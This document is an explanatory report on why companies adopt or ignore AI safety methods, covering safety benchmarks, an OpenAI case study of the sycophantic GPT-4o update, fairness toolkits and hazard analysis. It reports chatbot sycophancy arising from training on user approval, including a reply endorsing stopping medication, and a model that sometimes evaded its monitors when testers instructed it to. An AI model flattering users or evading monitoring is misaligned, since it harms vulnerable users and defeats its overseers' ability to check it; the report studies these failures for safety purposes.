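Many of the lessons from tools that check code should also apply to AI. Safety teams and product teams have limited time, lose patience with false alarms and need someone to maintain their tools. They are probably also more likely to act on a bad result while they are still choosing training data than just before launch, much as programmers are more likely to act on a comment in code review than on a nightly list of warnings.

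The comparison is limited because warnings about a chatbot are harder to check than warnings about ordinary code. A programmer who doubts a warning can often run the program on the same input and see whether it crashes. A chatbot may give a different answer when someone repeats a question, because its output is usually partly random. Reviewers may also disagree about whether a reply is flattering or merely tactful. Disagreement is at least as much of a problem for fairness toolkits, whose users may not agree on what a fair result would be.

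Confirmed faults are also harder to repair in AI models than in ordinary software. Infer traced a fault in OpenSSL, a widely used security library, through 61 steps to a single line where the program used a value that might not exist. Facebook's team reported 15 faults, including this one, and OpenSSL's developers fixed them all. No single line of code makes a chatbot flatter its users. Its developer can retrain it, but that adjusts a huge number of weights at once and may change other behaviour, as when models trained to sound warmer made more errors. The developer can also add a filter, which blocks some bad replies but doesn't change the model's tendency to flatter.

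After fixing the code, a programmer can run the checker again to see whether the warning has gone. But a model that passes the same test after retraining may have improved only on questions like those in the test. Google fixed every existing case that its compiler checks flagged and blocked new ones. A company can't do the same for flattery, because nobody can list all the conversations in which a model might flatter someone.

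Google counts a correct warning as a false positive if nobody acts on it. By that standard, even a perfectly accurate detector would fail if the company using it had no practical way to respond to its alarms. Research papers usually report accuracy and leave the response to the company.

Formal verification has a similar limit. Donaldson is working on Keystone, a project to prove that the software running a language model is correct. This software is a good target because it has a clear specification, a mathematical function that determines the model's next word from its weights and the preceding text. The proof could rule out errors in the software that computes this function, but it wouldn't show whether the model's answers are good. Nobody has a mathematical definition of unwelcome flattery, and if the function produces a flattering answer, the verified software would reproduce it exactly.

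## Why companies rarely base release decisions on public safety benchmarks

The few studies that have asked practitioners suggest that a good score on a public benchmark seldom determines whether a company releases a product, even though adopting a benchmark takes much less work than adopting formal verification or building a new detector. An engineer can download the questions, run the model on them and often have a score the same day.

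Some safety benchmarks contain requests a model should refuse, while others test for social bias or false beliefs. Because everyone uses the same questions, researchers can tell whether a new training method helps, and customers can compare products from different companies. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims with a test the developer didn't write.

### How a benchmark loses its value

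Problems with a safety benchmark can start before publication, when people have to decide which replies count as harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and he needed group training sessions and several rounds of rating to reach acceptable agreement. Another thought a benchmark should keep such disagreements, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes. A company that uses a benchmark accepts its developers' choice about whether to resolve these disagreements or keep them.

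Once a public benchmark's questions are online, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then do well only because it has seen them. One interviewee said that a prompt is valid only until someone shares it, and he gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once scores get close to the maximum. If one model refuses 495 of 500 harmful requests and another refuses 497, the difference could easily be chance. These scores don't show that either model is safe, because a popular product may receive so many harmful requests that even a 1% failure rate would produce many harmful responses.

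The harms also change. One interviewee mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, which an older set of medical questions would not cover.

Benchmark questions may also differ from what users do. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 68% tested only single exchanges, although real conversations are often much longer. About 81% covered only known risks with prepared triggers, and 89% used fixed data, which makes leaks and outdated questions more likely. About 79% relied mainly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of harm severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. The counts also give obscure benchmarks the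 same weight as popular ones, so they describe what researchers produce better than what companies could choose from.

Yu and colleagues also show how a refusal rate can mislead. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often users make such requests:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of its requests for hateful or toxic content. Hateful requests were almost three times as common in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Combining the refusal rates with these frequencies gives an estimate of about 11 harmful replies per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate, even though the refusal rates are similar. These estimates assume that the benchmark's prompts resemble real requests, which is doubtful. A company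 can get better estimates by building tests from its own traffic.

### When a safety score mostly measures ability

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing from the start. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety scores simply rose as models became more capable. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that differed most between models, and used that sum as each model's capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation between the models.

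Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer result.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
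|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the answer is unclear | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

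Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that this allows "safetywashing", in which a company presents a more capable model as progress on safety. These benchmarks can still measure something important, since a model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients whatever the reason. But a company with a more capable model can expect a better score without doing any safety work, so the score will rarely give it a reason to delay a release. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

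For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already found that accuracy on the BBQ questions that supply enough information to answer was strongly correlated with capability. Even so, Desai and colleagues report that recent commercial releases often include BBQ accuracy as their only bias result.

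Safety may not be a single quality that a benchmark can measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined eight benchmarks across 134 models and found that three separate abilities explained 77% of the variance in results, compared with 47% for one. One of the three was strictness. Stricter models scored higher on tests of harmful requests and lower on a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. A company that chose its model using only tests of harmful requests could end up with a product that turns away many legitimate users.

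A benchmark's correlation with general capability also depends on how it is scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, in which a model reads records of an AI agent's work and labels each one safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1 on R-Judge's headline measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. The correlation between models' scores and their general knowledge was 0.71 when recognising safe and unsafe records earned equal credit, but only 0.16 when just the safe records counted. Some of the correlations that Ren and colleagues found might therefore have been different under another scoring rule.

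### What practitioners use instead

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad result was more likely to rule a model out than a good one was to get it approved. In research, a better score could be enough, and one team leader said that a paper that didn't beat the benchmark wouldn't get published. People working on products and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and they couldn't learn that from its scoring higher than last year's model.

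One software developer said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. A scientist who built benchmarks for safety-related features said he got nervous when colleagues called a model ready to launch because it did well on one. But he also described late nights when a colleague looked for a better version of the model before release because the results were disappointing. So benchmark results could affect what a company shipped, even if they weren't enough to justify a release.

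Many practitioners built internal benchmarks for their own uses and also relied on red-teaming and on people trying out the model. One scientist couldn't use public benchmarks for safety because his company had its own policy on what counted as safe. Another company tested its models by hand because the differences that mattered were too subtle for automatic scoring. An engineer who built tests for industrial customers kept the data private and made sure model providers wouldn't train on it.

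Hardy and colleagues compared these answers with a standard theory of why people adopt new technology. Public benchmarks were easy to run and came with the necessary software, and there was plenty of social pressure to use them, but they weren't useful for the decision at hand. This supports the explanation that some methods aren't good enough and counts against the idea that companies don't know about them. However, the interviews took place in September 2024, and only some of them concerned safety.

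### No news, no upkeep

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, four in industry and one at a university. The developers generally didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put his on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other companies had adopted it. Those in industry didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could keep adapting as the product changed.

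Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. The others hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. One said he had meant to maintain his but had little incentive to because he had heard nothing about adoption. The mental-health researcher would have needed new data, which was hard to get.

This can become a loop. Developers who hear nothing about how their benchmark is used stop maintaining it. Its questions leak or go out of date, which gives companies another reason to build their own tests, so the developers hear even less. The evidence for the first step is mainly one person's explanation, and the later steps are an inference from practitioners' complaints about leaked, saturated and irrelevant questions. None of these studies followed a benchmark over several years to see whether neglect came before the loss of users.

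Academic incentives probably contribute too. A researcher told Hardy and colleagues that conferences tend to reject new benchmarks because they don't introduce a new method, so a doctoral student gets little credit for making one. Updating an old benchmark would presumably bring even less.

Five interviews are far too few to estimate how common any of this is. Even if half of all benchmark developers kept their work up to date, a random sample of five would include at most one of them about 19% of the time. The sample also wasn't random, since Li and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media. The interviews are better evidence that the loop can occur than that it's typical. However, they are consistent with an earlier review, *SafetyPrompts* (2024), which found that the publications accompanying new models used only a small fraction of the available safety datasets,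 and that each developer made its own selection. Some of the silence may therefore accurately reflect how few companies were using the benchmarks.

### Why public benchmarks are still worth repairing

If companies relied only on internal tests, customers couldn't compare their products, and a company could quietly drop a test that its new model failed. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided these problems in 2025 by running their internal tests on each other's models, but that covered only two companies. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees valued public safety benchmarks because they could hold developers to a standard they hadn't set themselves. But she found many existing benchmarks "quite lacking" and worried that they gave a false sense of safety.

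Some fixes are fairly simple. Ren and colleagues want developers to report how each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. Yu and colleagues ask developers to state which risks their benchmarks leave out, which developers did for only 34% of the 210 benchmarks. They also ask developers to record the exact versions of models and scoring instructions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They should then check whether the benchmark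 measures that directly, report the uncertainty in the score, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

These practices would prevent some of the mistakes above, but the draft deals mainly with what models can do. According to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, checkable and stable. They are less useful for subjective or changing tasks, which make up much of safety testing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends adding repeated runs and a measure of how severe failures are, because an average can hide a rare but disastrous failure. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends that outside evaluators check for leaked questions and scores near the ceiling, but it doesn't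 cover red-teaming or tests of how a model tends to behave.

Keeping the questions secret would prevent most leaks. NIST has started a voluntary programme in which it tests models on data their developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and video-based public safety tasks, so the programme doesn't yet test whether chatbots behave safely. Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to find. One person Hardy and colleagues interviewed had read through MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, and found questions that were irrelevant or wrong. Outsiders couldn't read a hidden test, so someone independent would have to check it for them.

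Even with better questions, benchmark developers wouldn't know whether anyone was using their benchmarks. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST, which already works with both companies and academics, could collect this information and pass it on. They also want shared rules for when to update or retire a benchmark, and ask companies to publish at least a general description of their internal tests. Companies could do this without revealing the questions, and benchmark developers would learn what the public tests were missing.

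## How safety findings are weighed in a company's release decision

Companies seldom publish how they weigh safety findings when deciding whether to release a product, but OpenAI did so after it withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, lists the pre-release checks, what they showed and why the company launched the update anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and some of what they heard is inconsistent with OpenAI's account.

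### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. To update it, OpenAI tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a new version. During post-training, OpenAI rated the model's answers using reward signals that it chose and weighted. These covered things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer.

OpenAI trained the April version with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

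| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April version | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported | Could block the launch |
| Tests for invented facts and deception | Misbehaviour by the model itself | Not reported | Mostly tracked progress |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good | Evidence for launching |
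| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it felt slightly off | Evidence against, overruled |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it | Evidence for launching, and decisive |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process had none | None | None |

OpenAI ran an A/B test of a new version of ChatGPT, giving it to some users and comparing their responses with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team. However, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version did too much to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI gave the favorable test results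 more weight than its testers' impressions.

Those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model could do well on such a test either by learning to flatter people or by becoming more helpful. The testers had noticed the difference, but they had no score that measured it.

OpenAI began the launch on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the reported answers, including one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

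The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman had written made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn version was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. A test for sycophancy would have been useful for the other versions too.

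### Research that hadn't reached the release process

Researchers knew about sycophancy before 2025. One had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Georgetown Law also cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which predict which answers people will like and can supply the reward in training. These models often rated a convincing answer that confirmed a user's misconception higher than a more accurate one. This was a fairly direct warning about training a chatbot on users' approval. At least two sets of sycophancy questions were free to download, and OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

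OpenAI's own staff were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot reflects a user's feelings and views back at them, but OpenAI acknowledges that this work had not become part of the release process. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, but the finding was still a reason to be careful with an A/B test that counted frequent use as a success.

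OpenAI employed people who knew about the problem and could test any version they liked, so lack of awareness or access doesn't explain this failure very well. They lacked a test that someone was responsible for and that had a place in the release schedule.

The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone raised the problem. OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. If the employees are right, the finding reached the people preparing the launch but did not change the release decision.

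It's also uncertain whether the existing tests would have caught the fault. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), the former leader of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities writes that the company should have had tests for sycophancy, but also asks what they would have shown. The sycophancy benchmark that Ren and colleagues used checks whether a model repeats the answer a user prefers. A model could pass it and still call a bad business plan brilliant. OpenAI would probably have had to adapt the published tests to the way people talk to ChatGPT, which might have taken someone a few weeks.

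OpenAI first reported a sycophancy score for a new model in August 2025, about three years after Anthropic's test. That delay is short compared with Redwine and Riddle's 17-year average for ordinary software. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by the time of the April update, so even a relatively quick transfer came too late for many of them.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

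OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with deception, invented facts or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it had only rough measurements or testers' impressions, and even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing in some cases, and said it would publish the known limitations of smaller updates. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change may help, but a user who depends on a flattering chatbot could be satisfied with it for months.

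On 30 July 2025, Georgetown Law concluded that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had made the changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) answered part of the question eight days later. OpenAI had scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. It then tested the finished model on a fixed set of messages chosen to draw out bad replies. GPT-5 had a sycophancy score of 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

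Flattery dropped by similar amounts on test messages and in real traffic, which is encouraging because a model can easily improve on a test and nowhere else. The drops would be weaker evidence if the same automatic grader had supplied the reward and judged the results, since the model might have learned to avoid only the flattery that grader detects. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used separate graders. The test was clearly in regular use, but OpenAI gives no score at which it would have held GPT-5 back, so the test may have served only to track progress.

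That autumn, OpenAI again extended its standard safety tests for future models, adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide (*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*). Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update from 3 October, which OpenAI developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The update produced 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of what OpenAI wanted.

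OpenAI continued to test for emotional reliance. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports tests for emotional reliance and mental health in long simulated conversations, but it has no section on sycophancy. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI stopped testing for sycophancy or still does so without publishing the score.

The clearest new blocking test appears in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It is an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also restricted internal use of Astra at first and paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. As with sycophancy, the stricter tests came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI had begun to tighten its controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, which arose from difficult cybersecurity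 test problems.

OpenAI has therefore kept at least part of its promise. It built the missing test, reported the result for its next major model, and required models to pass some tests of their behaviour before launch. Its promise to listen more to testers' unease is much harder to check, because system cards report scores and might never mention that OpenAI delayed a launch because testers felt uncomfortable.

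### Releasing a model after a score has fallen

Companies have wide discretion in how they act on a safety test, even when they publish the results. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor on difficult conversations drawn from real use. The share of acceptable replies fell from 86.7% to 70.3% for gore and from 85.7% to 80.6% for disallowed sexual content. OpenAI released the model although both declines were statistically significant.

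OpenAI relied on other safeguards to make up the difference. A separate filter is meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching any user, and people whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 get further protection against sexual content and gore. The card mentions no additional filter that would protect adults from gore. This may be a sensible decision, since gore is probably less harmful to adults and the test deliberately used hard cases. But OpenAI says it runs these tests without the filters to make sure the model's underlying behaviour meets its safety bar. It doesn't publish that bar, so readers can't tell whether 70.3% was above it.

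OpenAI described the other declines in this group of tests as not statistically significant. The acceptable share fell from 90.4% to 82.7% for hate, a bigger drop than the significant one for sexual content, and from 100% to 94.3% for extremism. The extremism scores would fit a set of 53 conversations in which the old model failed none and the new one failed three. If the two models were equally safe, three changed results would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this decline couldn't have been significant in OpenAI's test. Even if every changed result is for the worse, a company needs at least six of them to call a decline significant at the usual 5% threshold.

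A rule that blocks a release only after a statistically significant decline is lenient when the test is small. The company could test the model on more conversations, or it could require evidence that the new model is no worse than the old one. The second rule would put the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, but it would also delay some safe models.

OpenAI had to weigh mixed safety findings when deciding whether to release GPT-6 Astra. In its alignment tests, Astra broke fewer restrictions than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI published both findings, released Astra, and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external uses in which the model operates tools. The extra monitoring is a relevant response to the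 second finding, but its value depends partly on Astra not trying to evade it. OpenAI's case for release rests on the first finding, that Astra is less inclined to misbehave.

### What 161 studies found inside other companies

OpenAI's documents cover a handful of decisions at one company. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies covering a much wider range of companies. The team started with 45 papers they already knew, searched research databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They collected 161 peer-reviewed studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, in which people who work on AI in industry were questioned or observed. The nine researchers read them all without help from generative AI and grouped the findings by theme.

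Much has improved since 2019. In the early studies, many developers hadn't thought of fairness as part of their job. Those who tested for it often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal, and some found biases by accident. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated staff, regular fairness tests and internal review boards. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. This is better evidence of change than a comparison between studies of different people, though the sample is small.

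The main obstacles have lasted throughout the period.

| Obstacle | Studies that report it (of 161) | What it looks like at work |
|---|---|---|
| Low priority | More than 120 | Too few staff, and evaluations squeezed into a product team's schedule |
| Lack of expertise | More than 120 | People in charge of fairness or privacy who don't understand the techniques |
| Methods too general to apply | More than 100 | Guidelines that don't say what to do at a particular stage or in a particular industry |

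About three quarters of the studies reported low priority and about three quarters reported lack of expertise, so at least half must have reported both. The two problems probably reinforce each other, because a company that gives safety work little time won't train people for it, and untrained people produce results that are easy to ignore.

Practitioners in several studies said short deadlines limited them to superficial checks for bias. When the work threatened to delay a launch or cost money, managers often pushed back. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies because they were trying to survive and usually had no specialist team. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives, Bughin found that organisations struggled to apply the guidelines large technology companies had published, partly because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

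The counts measure how often researchers heard about an obstacle, not how many safety methods it stopped. Most of the studies relied on interviews (106) or surveys (28), and only two ran controlled experiments. People who work on responsible AI, like people in most jobs, are also likely to think their work deserves more money. All nine reviewers had written studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research. That gives them useful experience, but they were also partly summarising their own field's shared beliefs.

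The bigger limitation here is that most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as the systems banks use to score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say generative AI remains under-studied and call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, whose problems may be quite different from a bank's.

### When people use a fairness toolkit badly

Companies have adopted fairness toolkits but often misused them. Toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 are free software that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently, and they may also offer ways to reduce the difference. Studies before 2022 repeatedly found that practitioners hardly knew these tools. Since 2023, several studies have found practitioners using them in daily work and adapting them to their own products.

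A toolkit offers several measures of fairness, which can give conflicting results. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. 60 people in group A would repay it, as would 30 in group B. The lender's model approves 48 of the 60 and 24 of the 30, and nobody else.

A measure called equal opportunity compares only applicants who would repay. The model approves 80% of them in both groups, so it looks fair by this measure. Disparate impact compares all applicants, and by this measure group B gets loans at half the rate of group A (24% against 48%). To approve 48 out of every 100 applicants in group B, the lender would have to lend to at least 18 people who wouldn't repay. Whether it should do so depends on why fewer people in group B can repay and on what the law requires. A toolkit can't settle this, and users who don't know how the measures differ may not realise there is a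 decision to make.

In a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues, many practitioners ran every measure in a fairness toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they had picked. With enough measures to choose from, almost any model will look fair by at least one.

In 2022, Deng and colleagues found another common error. Participants tried to remove bias against women by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. This usually doesn't work, because a model can often infer sex from other information, such as occupation. Deleting the column can also make things worse, because the team can no longer measure how the model treats women.

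Explanation tools, which show what features of the data influenced a model's output, have caused similar trouble. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists trusted charts they didn't fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious model behaviour that they might otherwise have questioned. Deng and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 that found the same kind of excessive trust.

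A team that misuses a safety toolkit can gain false confidence in a model and release it when it should have fixed it. Anyone who measures adoption by counting downloads, or even regular users, would still count this misuse as successful adoption.

Training would help, and many of the studies recommend it. Researchers can also design tools with the people who will use them. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed something new for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Farsight, for example, which Wang and others designed with ten practitioners, helps teams identify possible harms while building a prototype. Practitioners generally welcomed such tools in these studies, but, as with the collaborations in ordinary software, people who helped design a tool are probably easier to please than other users.

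### Do companies avoid the cost or doubt the evidence?

Critics often say that companies reject safety measures that would lose them users, time or money. Companies can reply that it would be unreasonable to delay a product over every vague worry. A simple calculation shows that these explanations are closely connected, although they sound like alternatives.

Suppose that delaying a release costs *C*, that releasing a faulty model does harm *H*, and that the company would find and repair the fault if it waited. If the chance of a fault is *p*, waiting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the delay costs 1 and the harm is 20, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 5%. But suppose the company suffers only a tenth of the harm and users suffer the rest. If the company considers only its own losses, it will wait only when the chance is above 50%. Its managers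 can honestly say that a 20% chance is too weak a reason to delay, even though users would be much better off if the company waited.

A company's incentives therefore help determine how much evidence it demands. One sign of this is that it demands more evidence to delay a launch than to go ahead, as OpenAI did in April 2025. It launched a model on the basis of a small trial that measured whether people liked it, rather than delay a week because of experienced testers' doubts. The evidence of sycophancy was weak, but mainly because OpenAI had never included a test for it in the release process.

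But hindsight makes the decision look worse than it was. If testers felt something was slightly off about every update, and most updates turned out fine, ignoring their doubts was reasonable. OpenAI hasn't published how often those doubts proved justified. Some people have also linked the failure to cuts in safety work. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report, published two weeks before the launch, that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety tests. The cuts may have made the company less careful in general, but they didn't remove a sycophancy test, because OpenAI had never had one.

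OpenAI's choice of which version to restore fits better with the explanation that a less sycophantic version would have meant losing some ability. OpenAI knew by then that users objected to flattery, but it restored a sycophantic version to keep that version's gains in ability.

GPT-5 is evidence that companies sometimes accept a commercial cost to make a model safer, at least for a while. OpenAI trained it to flatter less, and some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI thus came under pressure to win users back, and the emotional reliance tests it also added in October are perhaps most useful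 in that situation.

The blocking evaluation for Astra also burdens OpenAI, because its own engineers have to wait for the new model. But much of the danger from a misaligned model inside OpenAI would fall on the company itself, so it had more reason to run this test than one that mainly protects outsiders. The case therefore fits the cost explanation, even though OpenAI did the safe thing.

Studies of responsible AI support both explanations. Complaints about deadlines and staff fit the cost explanation, as do the arguments practitioners use to persuade their managers, which appeal to the company's reputation, customers' demands and the risk of breaking the law. But vague guidelines and toolkits that mislead their users are weak methods, and managers have good reason to doubt them. Google, for example, has a sound reason to switch off any code check that too many developers find unhelpful,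 because such a check provides poor evidence.

A company that wants outsiders to believe it weighs evidence fairly could record, before each test, which result would delay the release, and later publish how often it kept to that rule. OpenAI could also count how many of its testers' warnings turned out to be right. If one in five were right, a week's delay for each warning would probably hurt the company less than having to withdraw another update.

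## Adoption through standards, law and outside audit

A company that writes its own rule for delaying a release can also change it. Makers of aircraft, trains and cars have less freedom because regulators and industry standards set much of the safety evidence they must produce, so they adopt methods that produce it. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that regulation drives most professional hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could cause harm. Hazard analysis is also more common in regulated industries such as aerospace, car-making and healthcare.

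Standards often tie the amount of safety work to the danger. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) give the example of safety integrity levels, which car makers apply under the international standard ISO 26262. The company assesses the risk from a hazard, uses that assessment to determine a target level, and then works out how much it must reduce the risk to reach that level. Hazard analysis therefore has a place in the schedule without anyone having to argue for it, unlike the sycophancy research at OpenAI.

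### Fault trees and STPA

Fault tree analysis came from Bell Laboratories, and Boeing later adopted it. According to *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (2024), the aerospace, car, chemical, nuclear and software industries now use it widely. The analyst starts with an accident and works backwards through the failures that could cause it, linking them with "and" if all of them must happen and "or" if any one is enough.

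Imagine a car that brakes automatically when its camera or its radar detects an obstacle. It will fail to brake if the brakes are broken, or if the camera and the radar both are. Suppose the brakes fail on one journey in 100,000 and each sensor on one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that the system fails on a given journey is about

0.00001 + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000011

or 11 in a million. The brakes account for 10 of the 11, so a third sensor would hardly help. But suppose heavy spray blinds both sensors at once on one journey in 10,000. The chance rises to about 111 in a million, ten times the first estimate, although neither sensor has become less reliable on its own.

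The car can also crash when every part works as its designers intended. STPA is meant to find these cases. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, then asks how each command could be unsafe.

| How a command can be unsafe | The command to brake, in this example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The computer mistakes a stopped lorry for a road sign |
| Given when it is dangerous | The car brakes hard for a plastic bag, with a lorry close behind |
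| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes after the driver has begun to swerve |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The brakes release when a pedestrian leaves the camera's view but is still in the road |

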